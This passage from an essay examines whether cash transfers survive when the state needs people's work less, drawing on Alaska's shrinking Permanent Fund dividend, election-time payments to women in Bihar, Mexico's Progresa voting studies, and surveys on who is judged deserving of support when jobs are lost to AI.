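Voters wrote protection for the fund's capital into Alaska's constitution, but legislators created the dividend by ordinary law, so it has no constitutional protection. The dividend formula is still in the state's statutes, but nobody can make the state pay the amount it sets. American mothers on cash aid had earlier faced a similar limit when the courts gave them a right to a hearing but left the size of their benefits to the states.

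### What the formula promised and what people got

Since 2017 legislators have chosen the size of the dividend themselves. A 2018 law limits what they may take from the fund each year to a percentage of its market value. This money pays for both dividends and public services, and the law did not set how much goes to each.

Keithley, who runs a group that campaigns for the dividend, says no official source regularly publishes what the formula would have paid, so the amounts in the table come from several places. The 2016 figure is from an opinion piece in the Alaska Watchman (2026), and the 2017 figure is an estimate by the Alaska Dispatch News (2017). The 2019 figure is the formula total in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Fund Financial History & Projections* (2020) divided by the number of people paid, without the usual deductions. The last three figures are what Governor Mike Dunleavy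 proposed to pay under the formula, as reported by the Juneau Empire for 2024, NASBO (the association of state budget officers) for 2025, and the Office of the Governor of Alaska for 2026.

| Year | Formula amount | Dividend paid | Share of formula | Extra energy payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2,052 | $1,022 | 50% | none |
| 2017 | about $2,350 | $1,100 | 47% | none |
| 2019 | about $2,980 | $1,606 | 54% | none |
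| 2024 | $3,513 | $1,404 | 40% | $298 |
| 2025 | $3,892 | $1,000 | 26% | none |
| 2026 | $3,650 | $1,000 | 27% | $200 |

Sabbatini's *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget* reports that the 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after inflation. Since the first cut, the dividend was most generous in 2022, a year the table leaves out. The Legislative Finance Division's *PFD Payment/Person, FY19-25* (2025) shows that dividends took half of that year's draw and that each person got $2,622 plus $662 for energy costs.

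Alaska also held elections in 2022. Brooks points out that legislators since 2020 have approved larger dividends in election years than in others. The average, including energy payments, was $2,062 in 2022, 2024 and 2026, compared with $1,142 in 2021, 2023 and 2025. This suggests that votes influence the amount, but the pattern is partly a coincidence, because oil prices were unusually high in 2022 and 2026. In January 2026 legislators expected oil to sell for about $62 a barrel and were discussing a much smaller dividend. By mid-May, after war with Iran had begun, the price was about $116.

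### Effects on work and poverty

The usual objection to giving everyone money is that people will work less. Almost everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so to test this, Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared the state with an artificial Alaska made by combining other states, a method called synthetic control. Their mix of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota closely matched Alaska's employment rate between 1977 and 1981 and broadly matched its population and industries. Any gap that opened after 1982 could then be an effect of the dividend.

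Between 1982 and 2014, the share of Alaskans aged 16 and over who had a job averaged only 0.1 percentage points above that of the artificial Alaska. Jones and Marinescu then repeated the comparison 1,836 times across all the states and many starting years, pretending each time that a dividend had begun. About 94% of these comparisons produced a larger gap than the real one, so the real gap is no evidence of any effect.

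The share of Alaskans in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points from a base of about 10%. The increase was concentrated among married women. Some full-time workers may have cut their hours, or people without jobs may have started working part-time. The increase is a less secure finding because it nearly disappears when Jones and Marinescu compare Alaska with Washington alone.

The employment result is also less certain than "no effect" suggests. The margin of error runs from a fall of 3.0 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. Studies of lottery winners imply that payments of this size should reduce employment by about 1.7 points, which is well within that range. Jones and Marinescu think people did respond somewhat like lottery winners, but that spending the dividends created enough local jobs to offset this. That is plausible, though their evidence, a comparison between industries, relies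 on poorly matched states. The average household also received only about $3,900 a year, which is not enough to live on in Alaska, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to a payment they could live on.

An equal payment to everyone raises poor people's incomes by the largest percentage. A family of four with $30,000 from other sources got $4,800 in 2026, which raised its income by 16%. The formula would have paid the family $14,600 and raised its income by nearly half. Fortune (2025) reports that some Alaskans spend the money on new tyres or a winter holiday, while for others it is a vital supplement in places where groceries and fuel can be very expensive. In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 40% of respondents said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives.

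Poor families would gain less if the state had cut other help to pay for the dividend. Jones and Marinescu found no significant change in welfare spending after 1982, but a possible fall in education spending. They regard both results as only suggestive.

### Why voters did not save the full formula

The full dividend would have cost about $2.4 billion in 2026, almost as much as the departments of education and health combined, which Brooks puts at $1.4 billion and $1.1 billion the year before. Dunleavy's budget would have paid for it by running a $1.5 billion deficit and spending more than half of the state's main reserve. The legislature instead paid $1,200, including the energy money, and gave schools an extra $144 million, which would have added roughly $225 to each dividend. In 2025 legislators had also cut public services while reducing the dividend to $1,000 (Alaska Public Media, 2025),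 so they were not simply using dividend money to expand government.

Alaska could afford more of both if it taxed incomes again. In 2023 the state senate passed a new dividend formula that would have paid about $1,300 without new taxes, and up to twice as much if the legislature raised another $1.3 billion a year and rebuilt its savings, according to The Alaska Current's *Senate passes new PFD formula, hoping to break through gridlock* (2023). The formula never became law. Dunleavy kept proposing the full dividend, and in January 2026 he also proposed a temporary, seasonal sales tax, which the legislature did not adopt.

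Keithley says the dividend cuts are effectively a tax. He quotes Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, who called a cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed". The 2026 payment was $2,450 a person below the formula amount, or $9,800 for a family of four. That is almost a third of a $30,000 income but less than 3% of a $400,000 one. An income tax that raised the same amount would cost the richer family far more, so that family has good reason to prefer a small dividend. The poorer family would gain from a larger dividend, but its children probably go to public schools funded from the same money. Unlike pensioners, who can demand higher pensions at other people's expense, Alaskans who demand a higher dividend are asking for money that would otherwise pay for their own services.

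The budget rules also favour small dividends. A simple majority in each chamber can pass a balanced budget, but drawing on the main reserve takes three-quarters of each chamber. A dividend paid under the full formula could therefore fail even if most legislators wanted it. Social Security pensions are safer because they need no yearly vote.

Voters have cared about the dividend. They twice elected Dunleavy, and Persily (2026), in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer*, complains that candidates promise bigger dividends every election year. But voters also elected legislators who approved smaller dividends than Dunleavy asked for, and they may well have wanted large dividends, good schools and no income tax at once.

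The state-dependence argument does not explain why Alaska cut the dividend in 2016, since the state needed its residents' work no less than before. A shortage of money explains the cut much better. But the fund now holds about $147,000 per dividend recipient, and legislators still argue over a few hundred dollars per person. Schools, low taxes and savings for the future compete with the dividend however large the fund becomes, so Alaska offers little reason to hope that a government made rich by machines would have no reason to ration support.

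### Ending the dividend or protecting it

Few Alaskan politicians have proposed abolishing the dividend. In June 2026 Walker, who was running for governor again, suggested ending it with a final payment of $10,000 to each person (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). By August he wanted to pay a dividend, according to the headline of another interview (Stone, 2026, *Former Alaska Gov. Bill Walker wants to boost development, stabilize finances*). He was not among the four candidates in a late-September poll (Brown, 2026, *Alaska Gubernatorial Race*), though he may have lost support for reasons other than the dividend.

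His offer was worth less than three years of dividends under the full formula, but more than eight years at the 2026 rate. Each cut makes such an offer look more generous. Voters have so far made the dividend hard to abolish, but legislators have shrunk it by three-quarters without repealing the law that created it. If they keep shrinking it, Alaskans may eventually have little reason to resist its abolition.

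Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, the Democrat who won the election, wants to change the constitution's rules for the fund. In 2021 he helped lead a bipartisan group of legislators who agreed that the dividend should have constitutional certainty (Keithley 2026, *The fiscal amendment*). Keithley worries that the new amendment will protect the money for the government but not the dividend. Kreiss-Tomkins has also said that broad-based revenue, which usually means an income or sales tax, has to be part of the solution (Keithley 2026, *Does "Pro-Math" mean "Pro-Wealthy"?*).

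A constitutional amendment could reserve for dividends a fixed share of the money the state draws from the fund each year. Legislators could then no longer cut the dividend to balance the budget, although it would still fall if the fund did badly. Anyone who set up a public fund to share the profits from AI would face the same choice. A guaranteed share protects people from later governments that want the money for something else, but it also makes it harder for voters to redirect the money if they come to prefer spending it on schools.

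## Cash transfers and votes in India and Mexico

Alaskan employers need the work of most people who vote based on the dividend, but India's economy has much less use for many of its voters. Most Indian voters pay no income tax, though they pay taxes on what they buy, and decades of growth have created few good jobs for people without much schooling. But the state can now pay money straight into voters' bank accounts, and politicians have begun to compete for votes by sending cash, particularly to poor women and often shortly before an election.

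It is harder to establish whether the cash wins votes. The best evidence comes from a randomised programme in Mexico, but researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

### How the money reaches people

Since 2014 the Indian government has encouraged poor people to open basic bank accounts, called Jan Dhan accounts. Aadhaar, a national identity number tied to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, lets officials check that each claimant exists and appears on a list only once. A department can then pay everyone on the list at once, straight into their bank accounts, through what Indians call a direct benefit transfer.

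Benefits used to pass through local officials and party workers, who could take a cut or favour their supporters. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute, explains that rule-based transfers are supposed to prevent this. The institute found limited hard evidence of "schemes translating into votes", although many people assume that the transfers win elections.

Yamini Aiyar, who headed the Centre for Policy Research in New Delhi, recalls in *Citizen vs Labharthi?* (The India Forum, 2023) that Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned young voters in July 2022 against politicians who tried to buy them with "freebies". His Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) was by then highly skilled at the same method. Aiyar wrote the article after the BJP won three large states with a campaign built on its own welfare schemes. The rival Congress party had promised cash, cooking gas and mobile phones.

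### Ten thousand rupees in Bihar

Bihar is one of India's poorest states. In 2025 its chief minister, Nitish Kumar, governed in alliance with the BJP and faced an election in November. On 29 August his cabinet approved a scheme to give one woman in each family 10,000 rupees, about $110, as seed money for a small business, and possibly up to 200,000 rupees more later. Open's *The She Factor* reports that women aged 18 to 60 could apply if they did not pay income tax.

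Modi launched the scheme on 26 September by sending the money to 7.5 million women at once, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Another 2.5 million women got it on 3 October. Three days later the Election Commission announced the voting dates, which brought into force a campaign code of conduct for governments. The payments continued anyway, the Deccan Herald (2025) reported. Down To Earth's *Direct approach* puts the number of women paid at 15.1 million, about 42% of the state's women voters. At 10,000 rupees each, that comes to 151 billion rupees, or about $1.7 billion.

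Kumar's alliance won 202 of the 243 seats. Mukesh Sahani, an opposition politician, told reporters that this was "a clear case of the government using state money as a campaign lever" (Deccan Herald). Down To Earth calls the scheme decisive and notes that the alliance won 114 of the 130 constituencies (88%) where women voters outnumbered men. But the alliance also won 88 of the other 113 (78%), so it did very well in both groups. Women tend to outnumber men at the polls where many men have left to find work, and such places may differ in other ways too.

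The turnout figures are also hard to interpret. The Network of Women in Media, India reports that 71.6% of women voted, the highest share in Bihar's history, compared with 62.8% of men. But men's turnout also rose, from 54.5% in 2020, although the scheme paid only women. Officials had just revised the electoral roll, and removing names raises the turnout percentage even if nobody new votes. The removals can't explain the whole rise, since 4.4 million more women voted than in 2020, according to data in Down To Earth's *Bihar Verdict 2025* (2025).

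The Network of Women in Media has serious ethical concerns about the timing of the payments but does not credit the victory to the payments alone. Kumar had been building support among women since 2005, with policies such as free bicycles for schoolgirls and reserved government jobs for women. In 2025 his government also raised a pension from 400 to 1,100 rupees a month. A woman who gets that pension gains 8,400 rupees a year, so within two years she gains more from the increase than from the election-time payment.

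The opposition had promised poor women 2,500 rupees a month and lost. Voters may have doubted that it would pay, whereas the government's money was already in their accounts. The cash probably helped Kumar, but the scheme covered the whole state, so researchers have no comparable group of families outside it from which to estimate how much.

West Bengal and Tamil Nadu, which had been sending women monthly payments, elected new assemblies in 2026. That September, Business Standard's *Freebie frenzy vs women's empowerment* (2026) argued that women enjoy handouts as much as anyone but vote for meaningful political programmes. Politicians in the states that vote in 2027 are still offering women money. In Uttar Pradesh, the BJP plans to pay 20,000 rupees to one woman in each of 36.4 million poor families, and hopes to send the first half in December (Banerjee, *BJP Plans ₹20,000 Cash Assistance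 For Women In 3.64 Crore BPL Families*). The main opposition party there has promised every woman 40,000 rupees a year (IANS, *Annual aid of Rs 40,000 to every woman*, 2026). Sethi (2026) describes a similar plan in Uttarakhand in *Dhami government's 'Baini-Bhuli' scheme targets more than five lakh women*. Bajwa (2026) describes a four-way contest for women's votes in Punjab in *Sops, payouts, schemes*.

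### Citizens or beneficiaries?

Aiyar argues that the new schemes turn citizens who can claim rights into *labharthis* (Hindi for "beneficiaries") who owe thanks to a leader.

Aiyar cites research showing that India's years of fast growth tended to be years of slow job creation. East Asian governments invested in health and education because they wanted a productive workforce. She thinks India's politicians have lost faith that growth will employ everyone, so they compensate people with cash and goods instead. Drago and Laine similarly expect a state to stop investing in people whose work it doesn't need, but in India those people still receive transfers. In Aiyar's account, economic need affects whether a government builds up people's abilities, and elections affect whether it sends them money. But India's public schools and clinics were poor long before direct transfers began, so the transfers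 may not have displaced investment in them.

In the early 2000s, campaigners persuaded Indian governments to write some benefits into law, including paid work for rural households. The laws set out procedures for people to claim these benefits and hold officials to account, though Aiyar admits that governments implemented them only half-heartedly. In the newer system, she argues, a citizen is an entry in a database for officials to authenticate or delete, and has no active part in demanding better services. Prime Minister Modi's picture appears on the schemes, and in surveys before the 2019 election voters gave him and the national government more of the credit than they had in earlier national elections. Aiyar calls this "techno-patrimonialism", the sociologist Patrick Heller's term for rule through personal loyalty to a leader who uses technology to deliver benefits.

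In an official account of a video call, the Prime Minister's Office says that Ranjeeta, a claimant under the Bihar scheme, thanked Modi and Kumar for her gas cylinder, her house, free electricity and higher pensions, and said she would spend her 10,000 rupees on a water pump. The account is good evidence of how leaders like claimants to behave in public, but not of what claimants think in private.

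India Today NE's *Politics of Delivery* disputes the idea that benefits make citizens compliant, and treats it as an argument that appeals to urban policy circles. There is a good case for this view. A woman who votes for the government that paid her may be rewarding politicians for delivering, as voters are supposed to do in democratic theory. If she knows who is responsible for a payment, she can also blame them when it stops. She may also be freer than her mother was, because she doesn't have to go through a local party worker to get the money. Aiyar acknowledges that Indira Gandhi presented herself as the poor's provider decades before Aadhaar, so technology did not create this kind of politics.

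How claimants vote partly determines whether they depend on the leader or the leader depends on them. Researchers have been able to test claimants' voting behavior more rigorously in Mexico than in India.

### Mexico's Progresa experiment

Progresa began in 1997, after an economic crisis had pushed more than 16 million Mexicans into poverty. It paid mothers in poor rural households an average of $35 a month, about a quarter of household income, if their children attended school and the family went to medical check-ups and health talks. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had ruled for about 70 years, and an earlier poverty programme had boosted its popularity more than it had helped the poor. Officials therefore gave Progresa a fixed formula for choosing households and a new agency that bypassed governors. From 1998, they also informed families in printed materials that no candidate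 could grant or withhold the money.

To evaluate the programme, officials randomly chose 320 villages to start in September 1998 and made 186 others wait until January 2000. By the presidential election of July 2000, the first group had been in the programme for 21 months and the second for six. Mexico reports election results by precinct, each of which contained about six villages. In *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?*, De La O matched the villages to 417 precincts and compared the two groups. She found that early enrolment raised turnout and the PRI's vote.

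*Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?* (Imai, King and Velasco Rivera, 2018) reported serious errors in De La O's matching of villages to precincts. She had matched them by name, but census and election officials often used different names for the same village, or the same name for several. Her data added a town of more than 100,000 people to a precinct that consisted of six hamlets with 97 inhabitants in total. Because she calculated turnout by dividing votes by the adult population, such a mistake could badly distort it. Even in her own data, the effect on turnout falls from 5.3 percentage points to 0.3 after controlling for each precinct's turnout in 1994.

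Imai and his co-authors then located the villages by their map coordinates and used official turnout among registered voters. The table gives both sets of estimates in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

| Effect of early enrolment | De La O (share of adults) | Imai and colleagues (share of registered voters) |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | +5.3 (−0.6 to 11.3) | −0.5 (−2.3 to 1.2) |
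| Votes for the PRI | +3.7 (0.5 to 6.8) | +0.2 (−1.7 to 2.0) |

The correction is convincing and rules out effects as large as De La O's on these measures. A smaller benefit to the PRI is still possible. The party's estimated gain as a share of votes cast is 1.1 points, with an upper bound of 3.9.

In the published article of the same title, Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) added their own large randomised experiment on a second Mexican programme, which provided health insurance. They again found no effect on support for the governing party, and concluded that voters do not reward a government for a programme it has no discretion over.

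Filipovich, Niño-Zarazúa and Santillán Hernández (2018), in *Campaign externalities, programmatic spending, and voting preferences in rural Mexico*, accept the correction but doubt that conclusion. They quote a senior PRI politician who said of the government's social programmes, "we're going to use them to win the presidency". If families still waiting for Progresa voted for the PRI in the hope of getting it, comparing them with families who already had it would miss the effect. By election day even the late villages in the experiment had joined, so it compares long enrolment with short enrolment and has no villages outside the programme.

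Studies of other countries have more often found that such payments help governments win votes. *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* cites a 2021 review with generally positive results. De La O mentions research on Uruguay, where a cash transfer won support for the governing party even after the payments ended.

Progresa is also a poor guide to Bihar. Mexican budget rules forbade expanding the program in the six months before an election, whereas Bihar sent most of its payments in the last six weeks before the vote. Mexican officials were trying to keep politicians from taking credit for the money, while Indian leaders handed it out on video.

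### What elections have bought

Elections have brought poor Indian women money that an indifferent state would have had no reason to pay them. In Uttar Pradesh, for example, rival parties now bid against each other for these women's support. This counts against the state-dependence argument, at least while elections are competitive and the government needs to win them.

But 10,000 rupees spread over the five years between state elections is 167 rupees a month. A payment that a cabinet approves ten weeks before an election can also end soon after it. Electoral competition may force the next government to pay again, though Keshri (2025) warns in *Cash transfers, free electricity pay political dividend; may strain state's finances* that Bihar may struggle to afford its promises.

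Progresa lasted longer, although there is no evidence that it won many votes. The PRI lost the presidency in 2000, and the new government kept the programme and extended it to towns. It was still running in 2018, under its third name. A programme that voters don't associate with one party may be more likely to survive a change of government, because the new government has less reason to scrap it.

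Voting is also a poor way to correct a mistake about one person. If officials wrongly delete a woman from a payment list, she needs someone who must hear her appeal, as the Australians with Robodebt notices did, and she can't wait five years for an election. To vote, she also has to be on the electoral roll. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that the revision of Bihar's roll reduced the number of women on it from 907 to 892 for every 1,000 men, and cites an investigation that found more women were deleted in places where more women had voted. This is far milder than Kuwait's removal of citizenship and benefits together, but it also weakens people's influence over the state that pays them.

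Elections have so far done less for public services. A politician gets immediate credit for a bank transfer with his name on it, while a better school takes years and brings him little credit. Indians who can afford private schools and clinics have mostly stopped using public ones, and even many poor families pay for cheap private schools, so there is less pressure to improve public services. The payments also cannot replace jobs. People in Bihar complained to The Wire that 10,000 rupees was too little to start any business, and its reporter met a shopkeeper whose three sons were all unemployed.

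## Who is judged to deserve support when work is scarce

People without jobs can secure money through elections only if enough voters are willing to pay them. Voters' willingness depends partly on whether they think the recipients deserve the money, and a shortage of jobs might change who seems deserving.

### Five criteria

In 2000 Wim van Oorschot, a Dutch sociologist, proposed that people weigh five things when they decide whether somebody should get help. Researchers call them the CARIN criteria, after their initials, and *Who deserves what and why during the COVID‐19 pandemic* applies them to American benefits:

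- Control: how far people are to blame for their own situation.
- Attitude: whether they seem grateful for the help.
- Reciprocity: whether they give something back to society, or have done so in the past.
- Identity: whether they seem to belong to the same group as the person judging them.
- Need: how badly they need the money.

Van Oorschot used a 1995 survey that asked Dutch people how far 29 groups had a right to financial support. *Welfare State Deservingness in the Era of Mass Higher Education* (Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues, 2026) also cites his later comparison of European countries, in which people ranked the old as most deserving, followed by sick and disabled people, the unemployed, and then immigrants. The criteria explain this order fairly well, since nobody can help growing old and most old people have worked.

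Someone who lost a job to AI would do well on control and probably on need. Reciprocity would favour people who had already worked for years. Attitude is harder to predict, because unemployed people mostly show a good attitude by looking for work, and it is unclear how else they could show one if there were hardly any vacancies.

### Two sentences about a man on benefits

Americans have a reputation for disliking welfare and Danes for loving it. *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare* (Aarøe and Petersen, 2014) reports an experiment with about 1,000 people in each country. Each person read one of three descriptions of a man on social welfare, chosen at random. The first gave no other details about him. In the second, he had always had a job until he was injured at work, and he was very motivated to find another. In the third, he was lazy and could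 not be bothered to look for work. Everyone then said whether the government should make it harder for people like him to get benefits.

When they knew nothing else about the man, Americans were more sceptical than Danes about helping him. They were also more likely to associate welfare with laziness, while Danes tended to think of bad luck. When a longer description presented him as either injured or lazy, the difference between the countries became statistically undetectable. People in both countries wanted to help the injured man and opposed helping the lazy one.

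Aarøe and Petersen think that humans evolved to share with people who would return the favour and to watch out for cheats. That may be true, but the experiment would have had the same result if Danes and Americans had learned similar rules from their parents. It also doesn't show which criterion mattered most, because the injured man met nearly all of them. He was blameless, had worked all his life and wanted to work again. Someone whose occupation had disappeared might be just as blameless but have given up looking for work, and none of the three descriptions covers that case.

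Aarhus University quotes Aarøe as saying that politicians can easily change people's attitudes by calling claimants "lazy" or "unlucky". Something similar happened outside the laboratory in Denmark, where two claimants became nationally known as "Poor Carina" and "Lazy Robert". Robert said openly that he preferred welfare to a badly paid job. About four in ten Danes changed their opinion of social assistance afterwards, and most of them became less supportive.

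### Workers replaced by technology

People don't seem to blame workers replaced by machines, but they don't treat them as a special case either. In late 2018, 3,100 Spaniards of working age compared pairs of fictional unemployed people and chose which should have priority for a guaranteed income. The reason for the job loss varied at random. Respondents were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose somebody replaced by robots or software than somebody who had lost a job through low productivity. But they chose people who had lost their jobs to offshoring, foreign competition or bad management about as often as those replaced by machines, and they chose people who had fallen ill most often. Respondents apparently cared whether the worker was at fault, but otherwise cared little about the cause.

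The same people also read about a company that was dismissing almost all its staff. In some versions it hired new workers elsewhere, and in others it replaced them with robots. Around 57% wanted the government to compensate the dismissed workers and 79% wanted it to offer retraining, with little difference between the versions.

Americans think politicians should do something about layoffs caused by technology. In *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025) asked 3,500 American adults to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 people. Demand for political leaders to prevent the layoffs was 9 percentage points higher if the cause was new technology than if the company was going bankrupt, and 14 points higher if production was moving abroad. The researchers ran the survey in the winter of 2021–22, before ChatGPT. Because they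 asked about preventing layoffs, the results don't show how much money people would give the workers afterwards.

Need matters a great deal, and people judge it partly by a worker's prospects. In October 2024, Diessner and colleagues showed Americans pairs of recently laid-off workers who had all earned about $60,000 a year. Respondents were 10 percentage points less likely to choose a worker for extra government help if the worker had a college degree, and about 40 points less likely to choose a worker from an upper-class family than one from a lower-class family.

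The penalty for a degree was more than twice as large among respondents who strongly believed that graduates find new jobs easily. About half of the 3,916 respondents first read that computers, email and smartphones had benefited graduates and hurt other workers, and in this group the penalty grew by another 2.6 points. Diessner and colleagues deliberately left AI out, but they suggest that support for graduates could rise if AI took over their work. That seems likely if people believe AI is doing so. But there could be a period when many graduates cannot find work and the public still assumes they will be fine.

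### Jobs or money

Polls on AI itself show that Americans want the government to help displaced workers but would much rather it provided jobs than money. On 11 March 2026 Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, asked 6,594 Americans how the government should protect people from losing their jobs to AI. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) gives these results:

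| Preferred approach | Everyone | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make sure there are new, well-paid jobs | 54% | 57% | 53% | 51% |
| Give people money directly | 17% | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| Neither | 15% | 8% | 17% | 22% |
| Not sure | 14% | 13% | 15% | 15% |

Only a minority of each party's voters thought the government should not intervene, but more Trump voters held this view (22%) than wanted direct payments (13%). In the same survey, 58% preferred helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even at the cost of technology companies' profits, while 20% preferred incentives for those companies to keep innovating.

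*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, dismisses the report as a Democratic messaging document. It is right about the report's purpose, since the last part ranks videos by how much they increase support for Democrats. That is a good reason to be careful with the questions about profits, which practically lead people to side with workers, but less reason to doubt the preference for jobs over cash. A pollster looking for populist messages had nothing obvious to gain from finding cash unpopular.

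The wording is a bigger problem. One option promised well-paid jobs and the other only enough money to meet basic needs, so some respondents may have picked the larger income. The question also assumes that the government can create the jobs. A separate Blue Rose survey of 12,000 people asked about a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that a plurality wanted every citizen to own an equal share of the machines, but respondents still preferred a guaranteed job to a basic income. Even among young people and non-voters, the groups keenest on the idea, fewer than 30% welcomed the chance to pursue their own interests instead of working.

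Other surveys also show that Americans value jobs for more than the pay. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review, cites a poll in which 67% of Americans said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026) found that 65% supported a federal job for anyone who wants one, paid for by taxes on people earning over $200,000 a year. Support rose to 75% if only people earning over $1 million paid.

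A guaranteed job would help claimants on two of van Oorschot's criteria, because they would be giving something back and could show that they were willing to work. Gulf citizens with undemanding government posts already receive much of their share of the oil money through those posts. But a guarantee would make life harder for anyone who turned the job down, because they could no longer say that there was no work. Blue Rose tested campaign videos for a plan to protect people from AI, and one included the promise "As long as you're willing to work, your housing is protected."

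### Joblessness without blame in 2020 and 2021

The pandemic tested these attitudes. Tens of millions of people suddenly could not work, and hardly anyone could blame them because governments had ordered workplaces to close.

In March 2020 the US Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit until the end of July. It also created a benefit for self-employed people, who are not normally covered. Legislators chose a flat sum because many states' old computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's wages. The usual benefit plus $600 came to roughly the average wage, so people on lower wages got more than they had earned. In *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (2020), the economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that about three-quarters of eligible workers could get more from benefits than from their old jobs.

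Congress had broken the old rule of less eligibility on a huge scale. Some Republican senators objected and proposed capping benefits at a worker's previous wage. Their amendment failed 48 to 48, and the Senate then passed the bill 96 to 0. States also stopped requiring most claimants to look for work, and Congress sent most adults payments of up to $1,200, then up to $600, and then up to $1,400.

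This generosity ended when employers wanted workers again. The weekly supplement lapsed, then came back at $300, and was due to run until 6 September 2021. That spring, businesses complained that they could not find staff. Twenty-six states, all but one with Republican governors, decided to end some or all of the extra benefits early. *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (2021), by Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and others, used bank account data to track the effects. By early August, employment among people who had been on benefits in April had risen by 4.4 percentage points more in states that stopped paying in June than in states that continued. On average, people in the states that stopped paying had lost $278 a week in benefits and gained $14 a week in earnings.

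Before 2021 the US child tax credit gave nothing to parents without earnings. For that year Congress raised it from $2,000 a child to $3,000, or $3,600 for a child under six, and made the full amount available even to parents with no income. Half of it arrived in monthly instalments from July to December. Democrats needed Senator Joe Manchin's vote to continue the payments, but he wanted to limit the credit to parents who worked. They never got his vote, and the expanded credit lapsed. By the Census Bureau's broader measure, which counts tax credits and benefits, child poverty rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022. Other pandemic aid ended around the same time, so the end of the expanded credit does not explain all of the rise.

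In Britain, how much state support people got when they had no work to do depended heavily on whether they still officially had a job. Under the furlough scheme, the state paid 80% of the wages of employees whose firms had no work for them, up to £2,500 a month. Single people over 25 who had lost their jobs outright could claim about £410 a month in Universal Credit, apart from help with rent and children. That included £20 a week that the government had added in April 2020. The government never gave the £20 to nearly two million people on older benefits, many of them disabled.

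The government withdrew the £20 in October 2021. Three weeks later it announced that claimants with jobs could keep more of their benefit as their earnings rose, which did nothing for those without work. Ministers were evidently still willing to give money to people on low incomes, but wanted it to go to those who worked.

All this fits the control criterion, but governments also had their own reasons to pay claimants. For a few months, they needed most people to stay at home, and paying people was the easiest way to make sure they did. Economists also feared a depression if people stopped spending. The generous payments therefore don't prove that, when the state has no such reasons, voters will support people who can't work through no fault of their own.

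The experience also did little to improve views of other claimants. In *Welfare Attitudes in a Crisis* (2023), Robert de Vries, Ben Baumberg Geiger and their co-authors found that the British public thought people who claimed during the pandemic substantially more deserving than those who had claimed before it. Attitudes to benefits in general barely changed, apparently because people saw the new claimants as a separate group. *Who deserves what and why during the COVID‐19 pandemic* reports more encouraging findings from the United States, where people viewed recipients of both older and pandemic programmes favourably, though their views still varied by type of programme.

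### A model of the work norm

The pandemic was too short to show what happens to attitudes when most people are permanently out of work. The Swedish economists Assar Lindbeck, Sten Nyberg and Jörgen Weibull modelled this in *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State* (1999). They assumed that people feel some shame about living on benefits, and less of it the more other people do the same.

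In their model each person compares two lives. Someone with wage *w* works if

*u*((1 − *t*)*w*) > *u*(*T*) + *m* − *v*(*x*).

The left side is the value of their pay after tax at rate *t*. On the right, *u*(*T*) is the value of the benefit and *m* is the value of the extra free time. The last term, *v*(*x*), is the stigma of claiming, which falls as *x*, the share of the population on benefits, rises. Each person's choice therefore depends on how many others claim, and the same society can settle into very different patterns.

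Suppose that out of 100 people, ten cannot work and 20 earn so much that they would work even if claiming benefits carried no stigma. Without stigma, each of the other 70 would be £60 a week better off on benefits, counting the value of their free time. Suppose also that the stigma feels as bad as losing £1 a week for every person who works.

| People working | Stigma of claiming | Gain from claiming before stigma | What the 70 do |
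|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | £90 a week | £60 a week | all 70 keep working |
| 75 | £75 a week | £60 a week | the 15 who stopped go back to work |
| 55 | £55 a week | £60 a week | the 35 still working stop |
| 20 | £20 a week | £60 a week | all 70 stay on benefits |

When 90 people work, the shame of claiming outweighs the gain for each of the 70, so they all work. When only 20 work, the shame is too weak to outweigh the gain, and the 70 all claim. Both outcomes are stable because nobody wants to switch alone. The tipping point is 60 workers. If a crisis leaves 75 people working, those who stopped will all return to work when it ends, but if it leaves 55, the rest of the 70 will gradually stop working too.

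Lindbeck and his co-authors also let people vote on the size of the benefit. Their model could then produce either a low-tax society with a majority of taxpayers or a high-tax society with a majority of people on benefits. In the high-tax society, claimants can outvote workers whether or not the workers approve of them. The claimants' power is limited mainly by how much tax the government can raise. The example above keeps the benefit the same in both outcomes, but 20 workers would struggle to pay for 80 claimants, and higher taxes would make some of the 20 stop working. If the government could tax machines instead, it could avoid much of this difficulty.

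Partial automation could be worse for claimants than full automation. If machines take the jobs of all 70, only 20 people still work, so the stigma falls to £20 and claimants have a large majority. This is the hopeful forecast for an automated economy. If machines take only 40 of those jobs, 50 people still work and the stigma is £50. The 30 who remain in ordinary jobs would now each be £10 a week better off on benefits. If the economy still needs them, either employers must raise their pay by more than £10 a week or the government must make claiming less attractive. Cutting the benefit or adding tests and appointments would do that, but it would also hurt the 40 people with no jobs to go to.

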